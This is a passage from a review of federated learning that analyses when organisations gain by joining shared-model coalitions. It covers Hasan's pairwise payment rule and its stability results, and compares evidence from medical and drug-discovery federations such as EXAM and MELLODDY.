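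A client that trains alone has a payoff of zero. Both members of a pair receive the full vᵢⱼ, so a coalition's total payoff is twice the sum of all its pair values. The coordinator can apply the rule if, for every coalition that could form, this total is no more than the surplus.

To prove that a Nash stable partition exists, let P be the sum of the values of all pairs that share a coalition. When a client moves, P loses the client's pair values with its old partners and gains those with its new ones. The client's payoff changes by the same amount, so P rises every time a client moves to increase its payoff. There are only finitely many partitions, so these moves must eventually stop, and they stop only when no client can gain by moving.

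The proof depends on both members of a pair receiving the same value. If client 1 gained 1 from being with client 2, but client 2 lost 1 from being with client 1, client 1 would always want to join client 2 and client 2 would always want to leave.

The process may stop at a poor partition. In one of Hasan's constructions, four clients form two compatible pairs. Suppose each compatible pair has a value of 3 and every other pair has a value of −1. If all four train together, each gets a payoff of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. A client that left would be alone and get 0, so nobody leaves, and the total payoff is 4. If the two pairs train separately, which is also stable, the total is 12. A coordinator could propose the better partition, but finding the one with the highest P is computationally intractable in general.

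### Why affordable payments are not enough

The budget condition limits the total reward the coordinator can give, but doesn't ensure that it rewards the right coalitions. Hasan shows this with two clients that each produce a surplus of 0.5 alone and a much larger one together, say 100. If the coordinator sets their pair value to −1, each gets a payoff of −1 in the pair and zero alone. The only stable partition is therefore the one where both train alone. The total surplus is then 1 instead of 100, and the loss grows without limit as the joint surplus increases.

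No sensible coordinator would penalise such a productive pair. The payments in this example are affordable, so affordability alone can't guarantee a good outcome. Donahue and Kleinberg's game has a price of anarchy of at most nine, but that bound has no counterpart here, because clients in their game respond to their actual errors, not to payments set by someone else.

Hasan also proves a limit on how much total surplus is lost by choosing the stable partition with the highest P instead of the partition with the highest surplus. The loss is at most the amount the coordinator would keep in the surplus-maximizing partition. If the coordinator would keep a fifth of the surplus there, the price of stability is at most 1.25. The bound is strong when most of that surplus goes to the clients, but guarantees nothing when the coordinator keeps all of it.

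### An experiment with every possible coalition

Hasan tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with four clients, who each held between 800 and 3,200 photographs and had different mixes of classes. Each upload had a 60% to 95% chance of arriving, depending on the client. Four clients can form 15 coalitions, and Hasan trained each coalition's model 25 times. With five random seeds, each giving a different set of clients, this came to 1,875 training runs. Four clients can also be partitioned in 15 ways, so Hasan could check every partition for stability and total surplus.

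A coalition's benefit was 10 units per member multiplied by the model's accuracy above 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. For example, a coalition of three with 50% accuracy had a benefit of 10 × 3 × 0.4 = 12. A coalition's surplus was its benefit minus computing and communication costs. The table gives the total surplus, or welfare, averaged over the five seeds.

| Arrangement | Mean welfare | Shortfall from the best partition |
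|---|---|---|
| Best partition | 20.72 | – |
| Hasan's payment rule | 20.72 | 0% |
| Everyone trains alone | 20.12 | 3% |
| IFCA with two clusters | 18.23 | 12% |
| Everyone trains together | 15.26 | 26% |

The payment rule led to the best partition for every seed, in at most four moves. But in three of the five seeds, the best partition was for everyone to train alone. In the other two, one pair trained together and the other two clients trained alone. Cooperation therefore raised average welfare only about 3% above that of local training. The welfare figures imply an average accuracy of at least 60% for clients training alone and at least 48% for all four training together. The actual accuracies are higher by an amount that depends on costs.

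IFCA had little chance of doing well in this comparison because its two cluster models allowed at most two coalitions, while the best partition always had three or four. A fairer test would give IFCA four models or use clients that benefit more from cooperating.

Hasan also tried splitting each coalition's surplus equally among its members. This left no Nash stable partition in three of the five seeds, and clients that kept moving to increase their payoffs cycled without settling. Such instability is known to be possible in hedonic games, and Hasan measured it with only four clients.

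The result for the pairwise rule was less favourable when the benefit was 2 units per member instead of 10. Hasan excluded two seeds because one client in each no longer covered its costs even alone. In the other three, the price of stability was 1.29, 1.23 and 1.04, so the best stable partition lost up to 22.5% of the possible welfare. When Hasan resampled the measurements to check their reliability, the same partition came out best in only 30% to 55% of the resamples, compared with 69% to 100% at the higher benefit. The exact losses at the lower benefit are therefore uncertain.

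### What the experiment leaves open

Hasan used only four clients because measuring a coalition's surplus requires training it. Each training run took about 19 seconds on average, and twenty clients can form more than a million coalitions, so training each coalition once would take over seven months. A real coordinator would have to estimate most surpluses instead of measuring them. The study also covers only one dataset and one degree of difference between clients, so it can't show how often training alone is best in general.

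Estimating from pairs alone would take much less computation, and Hasan tested two ways to do it. In the first, the coordinator trains each pair together and measures how much accuracy changes. With five repetitions, this correctly identified whether a pair was compatible in 27 of 30 cases, judged against 20 separate repetitions. In the second, the coordinator compares the directions of the clients' updates, much as Sattler's method does. This was right in only 18 cases, and in all 12 errors it labelled an incompatible pair as compatible. Updates that point in similar directions are therefore weak evidence that two clients should share a model, at least for clients like these.

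A more basic limitation is that Hasan's clients want money, not a good model for themselves. They would accept a worse model if the payment made up for it, whereas Donahue and Kleinberg's hospitals leave a coalition when their own error rises. Hasan's assumption may suit companies that sell data or computing power, but not a hospital that will use the model on its own patients.

Hasan's baseline also values training alone in an unusual way. When a client trains alone, the coordinator still runs its model and keeps the surplus, while the client only has its costs covered. Every client therefore had a payoff of zero in the three seeds where training alone was best. A hospital that trained its own model would normally keep the benefit. Hasan notes that the coordinator can subtract the value of such an outside option from each client's payoff. But a higher outside option would require the coordinator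 to pay much more to hold a coalition together. If clients kept all of the 20.12 they produce alone on average, the best partition would leave only 0.6 to pay them with.

Hasan also assumes that the coordinator knows each coalition's benefit and each client's costs. The rule doesn't prevent a client from exaggerating its costs to get a larger payment.

### When the grand coalition does hold

Zal, Marchioro and Badia, in *Evaluating Coalition Stability in Federated Learning Under Voluntary Client Participation*, reach a much more favourable result for the grand coalition. They gave ten clients about 350 training samples each and let each one join a single federation or train alone. They trained logistic regression models and decision trees on two datasets, one for detecting spam emails and one for recognising activities such as walking or climbing stairs from body sensors. They then checked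 whether each possible group was a Nash equilibrium.

The grand coalition was an equilibrium in 95 to 100 of 100 trials, depending on the dataset and the model. Smaller groups were sometimes equilibria too. For decision trees on the spam data, such equilibria appeared 90 times over the 100 trials and averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 92% for the grand coalition. A federation that starts with the wrong group could therefore get stuck with a much worse model, as in Yi and colleagues' game.

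Zal and colleagues then corrupted some clients' data by adding noise, deleting values and changing a fifth of the labels. When more than 40% of the clients still had good data, the grand coalition remained an equilibrium about 90% of the time. This happened less often as more clients had bad data, because those with good data had less reason to join them.

The test data probably explain much of the difference from Hasan's results. Zal and colleagues tested every model on data pooled from all clients, which favours the shared model. A local model for the activity data, for instance, had to recognise the movements of people whose data it had not been trained on. The spam emails were also split at random, so those clients hardly differed before the corruption. Zal and colleagues leave out the costs of joining too. Their results are stronger evidence that similar clients with little data want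 to train together than that organisations with different data want to.

### Auctions, free riders and competitors

In *DualGFL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), clients form coalitions around intermediate servers. The coalitions bid to take part in each training round, and the central server pays the winners. Clients divide the payment in proportion to their data.

DualGFL looks for a Pareto optimal partition, one where no client can be made better off without making another worse off. This is a weaker requirement than stability. In the example with 5, 5 and 25 records, pairing B with C and leaving A alone is Pareto optimal because every alternative raises the error of B or C, but it isn't stable.

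Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested coalitions combined with an auction, using 50 clients on CIFAR-10. Average client utility (payment minus cost) was 5.5 times as high as with federated averaging, but accuracy rose only from 73.5% to 75.2%. Without the auction, accuracy fell to 66.3%. All the coalitions contribute to the same shared model, so clients with unusual data gain nothing from choosing their partners well. The experiment shows that payments and selection can make participation more rewarding, but it doesn't address bias.

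It also shows a problem with free riders, clients that contribute little but share in a strong coalition's success. When coalitions could have more members, they won more often but also attracted clients with less data. The average quality of the winning clients fell, while their average utility rose. The central server's total score was highest when coalitions were limited to eight members.

*Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) deals with self-interested organisations that may also compete with one another. Hasan's payment rule can represent part of this conflict, because the coordinator can assign a negative value to two competitors being in the same coalition. But competitors also care about each other's models when they train separately, which breaks the hedonic assumption. A rule based on pairs within one coalition can't capture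 that, and Hasan's proof of stability would no longer apply.

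## What real federations show about who joins and who gains

In simulations, a client leaves as soon as its own model outperforms the shared one, but real organisations rarely explain publicly why they turned a project down. The published accounts of a 20-site COVID-19 federation, a network of 21 Brazilian hospitals and a consortium of ten drug companies mention no organisation that stayed out or left because the shared model performed badly for it. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from some studies that compare shared and local models at each member site, showing which members would have had a reason to leave.

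### Brain scans from ten institutions

Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Federated learning in medicine*, trained models to mark cancerous tissue in brain scans. They split a public collection of scans from 210 patients by the ten institutions that had supplied them. The differences between the sites were real, but the federation was a reconstruction, so no institution had to decide whether to join.

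The study tested each institution's local model and the shared model on held-out scans from that institution. It scored them with the Dice coefficient, which measures how much the region marked by the model overlaps with the one marked by experts and equals 1 for a perfect match. The shared model scored 2.63% higher than the local models on average, and a model trained on all the scans in one place scored 3.17% higher.

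Yi and colleagues, who cite the study as a motivation for their game, note that some institutions did better with their own model than with the shared one, and attribute this to differences in the data. Sheller and colleagues don't name these institutions in their text, but they report how well each local model did on held-out scans from all ten institutions.

| Model trained by | Patients | Score on all institutions' scans |
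|---|---|---|
| Institution 1 | 88 | 0.824 |
| Institution 3 | 34 | 0.702 |
| Institution 2 | 22 | 0.628 |
| Institution 9 | 15 | 0.755 |
| Institution 10 | 5 | 0.745 |
| Institution 6 | 4 | 0.709 |
| All ten, federated | 210 | 0.857 |

Sheller and colleagues attribute the low scores of institutions 2, 3 and 6 to their having the least data. That fits institution 6, but by the paper's patient counts, institutions 2 and 3 have the most data after institution 1. Unusual patients or scanners are a more plausible explanation for those two, and would also make them the most likely to do better alone.

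The comparison slightly favours local models. Sheller and colleagues chose the version of each institution's local model that scored best on the same held-out scans they used to report its score, but they chose the shared model by its score across all institutions. An institution with five patients also had only one held-out patient per run, so some of the local models' wins may be luck.

Joining helped much more on patients from other institutions. On a separate test set from the same tumour-marking competition, the local models scored 0.732 on average and the shared model scored 0.858. An institution therefore has a strong reason to join if it expects its mix of patients to change, but only a modest one if it will use the model on patients like its past ones.

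Sheller and colleagues also left out one institution at a time and tested the resulting model on that institution's scans. These models averaged 0.835, compared with 0.857 on held-out scans when all ten institutions took part. The two test sets differ, but the gap suggests that an institution could stay out, obtain the finished model and lose only about 0.02. The excluded Reddit users in Yu and colleagues' experiment were in a similar position. Such projects can still grow when some institutions refuse to join. *OpenFL* describes a later working federation for the same kind of task, led by the University of Pennsylvania, with 71 clinical sites.

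### Predicting oxygen needs at 20 sites

*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes a federation that hospitals chose to join. The organisers recruited 20 sites in the Americas, Europe and Asia between March and May 2020. The shared model, EXAM, uses a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen support an emergency patient will need one and three days later.

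Dayan and colleagues compared EXAM with each site's local model on that site's own test patients. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who needed a given level of support above one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For predictions one day ahead, the average AUC was 0.795 for the local models and 0.920 for EXAM. For three days ahead, it was 0.760 for the local models and 0.899 for EXAM. Both kinds of model trained for the same number of passes over the data, so the local models weren't short of training time.

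The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* gives the number of cases at every site and the gains at six of them. The table shows the gains in predicting whether a patient would need any extra oxygen.

| Site | Cases | Gain in AUC from the shared model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,994 | 0.010 to 0.013 |
| 4 | 1,786 | 0.028 to 0.036 |
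| 5 | 1,065 | 0.033 to 0.040 |
| 6 | 853 | 0.078 to 0.094 |
| 8 | 637 | 0.052 to 0.062 |
| 12 | 346 | 0.040 to 0.057 |

The largest site gained least, as Donahue and Kleinberg's model would predict, but it still gained. Size doesn't fully explain the gains, since site 6 gained more than two smaller sites. The intervals also look too narrow, because site 12's is well above zero while a significance test in the same table gives a p-value of 0.08.

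One site gained more from joining because its data were unusual. Site 16 had 99 cases, nearly all mild, so its local model was trained on very few severe ones. The shared model was trained on severe cases from other sites and did better on the two in Site 16's test set. An atypical site can therefore have more reason to join if it lacks certain kinds of patient and the correct prediction for those patients is the same at every site.

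Dayan and colleagues report that EXAM did better at individual sites than any locally trained model. The results for the smallest sites are based on very few patients, because each site set aside a fifth of its cases for testing, or about five at the site with 24 cases.

EXAM also illustrates the weak incentive to contribute. The organisers published the model in October 2020, so hospitals that had contributed nothing could download it. At three Massachusetts hospitals that took no part in training, its average AUC for predictions one day ahead was 0.944, higher than the members' average. These hospitals belong to the same hospital group as several members, so the model might perform less well for outsiders elsewhere.

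### Hospitals that did better alone

A more recent study, *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025), reports losses as well as gains. It used records of 17,022 patients from 21 hospitals in all five regions of Brazil. The researchers trained local and federated versions of three kinds of model to predict death from 22 routine measurements, and tested both versions on the same patients at each hospital.

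| Kind of model | Average change in AUC from joining | What happened at individual hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.002 | 9 of 21 gained |
| Small neural network | +0.060 | Changes from −0.088 to at least +0.351 |
| Random forest | +0.053 | 16 of 21 gained |

Hospitals with fewer than 500 patients gained most from federated training. The smallest, with 86 patients, improved by 0.351 with the neural network and 0.368 with the random forest. At the two largest hospitals, local training was slightly but significantly better for logistic regression and the neural network. The largest drop, 0.088, was at the Hospital Estadual de Luziânia, in the Central-West. Wichmann and colleagues attribute it to patients whose data didn't fit the pattern the shared network had learned.

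The network therefore includes both kinds of client that the theories expect to stay out, those with a lot of data and those with atypical data. Size predicted the average gain better. With the random forest, hospitals in the Central-West averaged 468 patients and gained 0.131, those in the South averaged 397 and gained 0.095, and those in the Southeast averaged 1,217 and gained 0.025. But the worst loss was in the Central-West, the region with the highest average gain, so a coordinator that looked only at hospital size would have missed it.

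For most hospitals, the 95% interval for the change included zero, so many of the gains and losses could be due to chance. The smallest hospital's gain with the random forest could be between 0.09 and 0.63.

The gain with the random forest may also be partly due to a weak baseline. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, and each hospital built a share of the 550 trees in proportion to its patients, so the smallest built about three. If its local model consisted of only those trees, which the paper's description leaves possible, it was a very weak baseline. The similar gain with the neural network suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

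*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* shows a loss with a different cause at one of two University of Florida Health centres. For predicting a long stay in intensive care from data available before surgery, the shared model matched the local one in Gainesville, with an AUC of 0.90. In Jacksonville it reached 0.87, compared with 0.89 for the local model. But a model trained on both centres' data in one place also reached 0.89 in Jacksonville. The loss therefore came from how the centres trained the shared model, not from including Gainesville's patients, so a better training method might remove Jacksonville's reason to leave without the need to regroup the centres.

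### Ten drug companies

MELLODDY, a federation of ten competing drug companies, ran from 2019 to 2022. Its models predict whether a molecule will be active or toxic in laboratory tests called assays. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the platform. The main prediction tasks used about 100 million measurements from more than 40,000 assays, which the companies treat as trade secrets.

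All ten companies did better with the federated model than with their own. The typical improvement was 4% for classifying molecules as active or inactive and 2% for estimating the strength of an effect. The models could also make confident predictions for a 10% wider range of molecules.

The first two percentages are shares of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one. According to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the companies' own classification models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. A company that started at 0.7 and closed 4% of the gap would reach 0.712.

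Oldenhof and colleagues show the spread across the ten companies without identifying them, so their results can't be matched to company size. Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, quotes Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, a member company. He recalls that companies that put in a lot of data got little out, while those that put in little got more. This is one person's account, but it matches the hospital results.

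The project's main results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports that adding data kept improving the models, but by less and less. Gains were markedly larger for assays that measure how the body processes a drug and for standard safety tests. These experiments are presumably more similar across companies than searches for drugs against each company's own targets, so one company's results carry over better to another.

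### How federations accommodate differences

MELLODDY's design made it unlikely that any company would be much worse off. The companies jointly trained only the lower part of the network, the "trunk", which turns a molecule's structure into general features. Each company kept a private output layer, or "head", which turns those features into predictions for its own assays. If two companies' tests gave different results for the same molecule, each head could fit its own company's results. Bias could still enter through the trunk, but a head trained only on the company's own data could correct for part of it.

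The platform also offered what Oldenhof and colleagues call model fusion, which let a company compare its own models with the federated ones on separate data and keep the best for each prediction task. A company could therefore reject the federated model for some assays without leaving the federation. Oldenhof and colleagues don't say whether the reported gains include this step. If the gains do include it, it's less surprising that no company ended up worse off.

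Drug companies use the same outside laboratories for certain standard tests, and those that contributed data on such tests could also train a common head for them, which only contributors would receive. This comes close to a coalition within a federation, although every company still shared the same trunk.

The companies also tried giving members more equal influence. By default, each data point counted equally, so the companies with the most data dominated the updates to the trunk. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the default worked better for the federated model. With private heads, letting the largest members dominate the trunk apparently did little harm.

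The hospital federations did less to accommodate differences. Dayan and colleagues mention fine-tuning the model at each site as a possible improvement but didn't test it. Wichmann and colleagues found that the random forest was steadier than the neural network, because combining whole trees from different hospitals dilutes the effect of an unusual one, while averaging parameters can make the model worse for everyone. They suggest personalised models for future research. None of these federations trained separate models for groups of similar sites, so they provide no direct evidence about clustering.

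### Leaving is harder than the theory assumes

In Donahue and Kleinberg's game, a client can leave a coalition whenever it likes, but leaving a federation of competitors can reveal the departing member's secrets. Oldenhof and colleagues report that someone who sees a single company's update can tell with over 90% accuracy whether a particular molecule was in its data. MELLODDY therefore used secure aggregation to hide individual updates.

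If one company leaves between rounds, however, comparing the combined updates before and after can show which molecules were its own. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that let companies join or leave only in groups. Such contracts would forbid the single-client moves used to define Nash stability and individual stability, so the question would be whether several members want to leave together.

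Secure aggregation also prevents the coordinator from seeing how much each company's data improved the model, so schemes that pay members according to their contribution are difficult to apply. A federation that wants to reward its largest members would have to give up some confidentiality or rely on the members' own reports.

### What else keeps organisations out

*Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) lists common reasons to decline to join a federation. Members bear computing costs and privacy risks immediately, while the benefits are uncertain, delayed and shared with everyone. Members may also distrust each other, and hospitals with good data may not want to spend resources on a model that mostly helps those with poor data. The paper argues for these reasons without survey data, but they agree with the interviews by Kuo and colleagues.

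Legal work varies with the project. In *Federated learning improves site performance in multicenter deep learning without data sharing*, a study of prostate scans, three institutions needed agreements with the chipmaker Nvidia to share model parameters, but no agreement to transfer patient data. Each still needed approval from its own ethics board.

Money can be a larger obstacle. VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* puts MELLODDY's budget at €18.4 million. The drug companies paid €10 million, or about €1 million each, and most of the rest came from public grants. Without the grants, each company would have paid almost twice as much for the same improvement. Computing alone cost $1.19 million in the third year.

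Privacy protection affects model quality as well as willingness to join. Differential privacy would have given MELLODDY's members a provable guarantee, but Oldenhof and colleagues rejected it because it made the models too inaccurate. Strong protection added to reassure cautious members may therefore give others a reason to leave, as it did for some of the Reddit users in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

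Competition is the biggest concern for companies with the best data. BioCentury's *Federated learning requires more than big tech infrastructure* (2026) reports that some drug companies are joining federated networks, but that it is unclear how widely companies will participate, because one that contributes valuable data also improves its rivals' models. In Scientific Computing World's *How do you leverage federated learning models*, Niña Cortina, a co-founder of LiVeritas Biosciences, describes small companies' concern that federations are becoming exclusive clubs for large ones.

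Sometimes the coordinator turns clients away. The drug company Eli Lilly runs TuneLab, which lets other companies use some of Lilly's models in return for training those models on their data. More than 600 companies applied when it opened in 2025, and Amsen reports that Lilly had accepted about 50 by April 2026. Lilly interviews applicants to judge the quality of their science and to avoid unbalanced contributions.

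Some companies are also looking for alternatives to federation. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that it may be better to produce new data together and publish it than to build more complex federations. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, which is producing and publishing data on how proteins bind to small molecules. Engkvist objects that the companies' existing data aren't diverse enough. Regrouping the companies wouldn't solve that problem.

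These reasons probably keep out more organisations than a harmful shared model does. Where the shared model was worse than the local one, it was usually only slightly worse, and Luziânia is the clearest exception. But model quality can add to the other reasons for refusing even when the shared model is better. A lengthy contract negotiation may be enough to put off a data-rich organisation that expects its model to improve only from 0.70 to 0.712.

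### Refusals that nobody records

Published federations include only organisations that joined. Suppose an organiser invites 30 hospitals and the shared model would serve ten of them badly. If those ten decline, the study will describe 20 members that all gained, and readers will have no way of knowing about the others.

The four main studies fit this pattern. Sheller and colleagues divided up an existing collection, and the Brazilian hospitals already belonged to a research network. In both studies, some sites did better alone. In EXAM and MELLODDY, organisations signed up for the federation itself, and Dayan, Oldenhof and their colleagues report gains for all members. But the studies also differ in design, and MELLODDY's private heads alone could explain why none of its members lost.

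It's also doubtful that members of these two federations chose to join based on expected accuracy. The EXAM sites joined before there was a shared model to evaluate. Engkvist describes MELLODDY as an experiment to understand the technology, so its members had a reason to take part even if the models didn't improve.

Selection on other grounds can bias the results in either direction. Hospitals without the staff to prepare data within a few months were probably less likely to join EXAM, yet small hospitals with little data gain most from a shared model. Leaving them out makes the average gain look too small. When data-rich organisations decline because they expect little in return, the average gain looks too large.

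An organisation can also stop using a shared model without leaving the federation. A MELLODDY company that kept its own models for half its assays would still count as a member, and only the company would know. All ten companies said they had seen benefits for some kinds of assay and aimed to use the shared models internally, but Oldenhof and colleagues don't report how often a company chose its own model instead.

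Measuring how often bias keeps organisations out would require organisers to publish how many they invited, how many declined and why, and how the local and shared models performed for each member. Lilly's figures for TuneLab cover applicants but not companies that never applied. Wichmann and colleagues come closest to providing the performance results, since they report a local and a federated score for every hospital, but they didn't study whether a hospital like Luziânia would have refused to take part if it had known its score.
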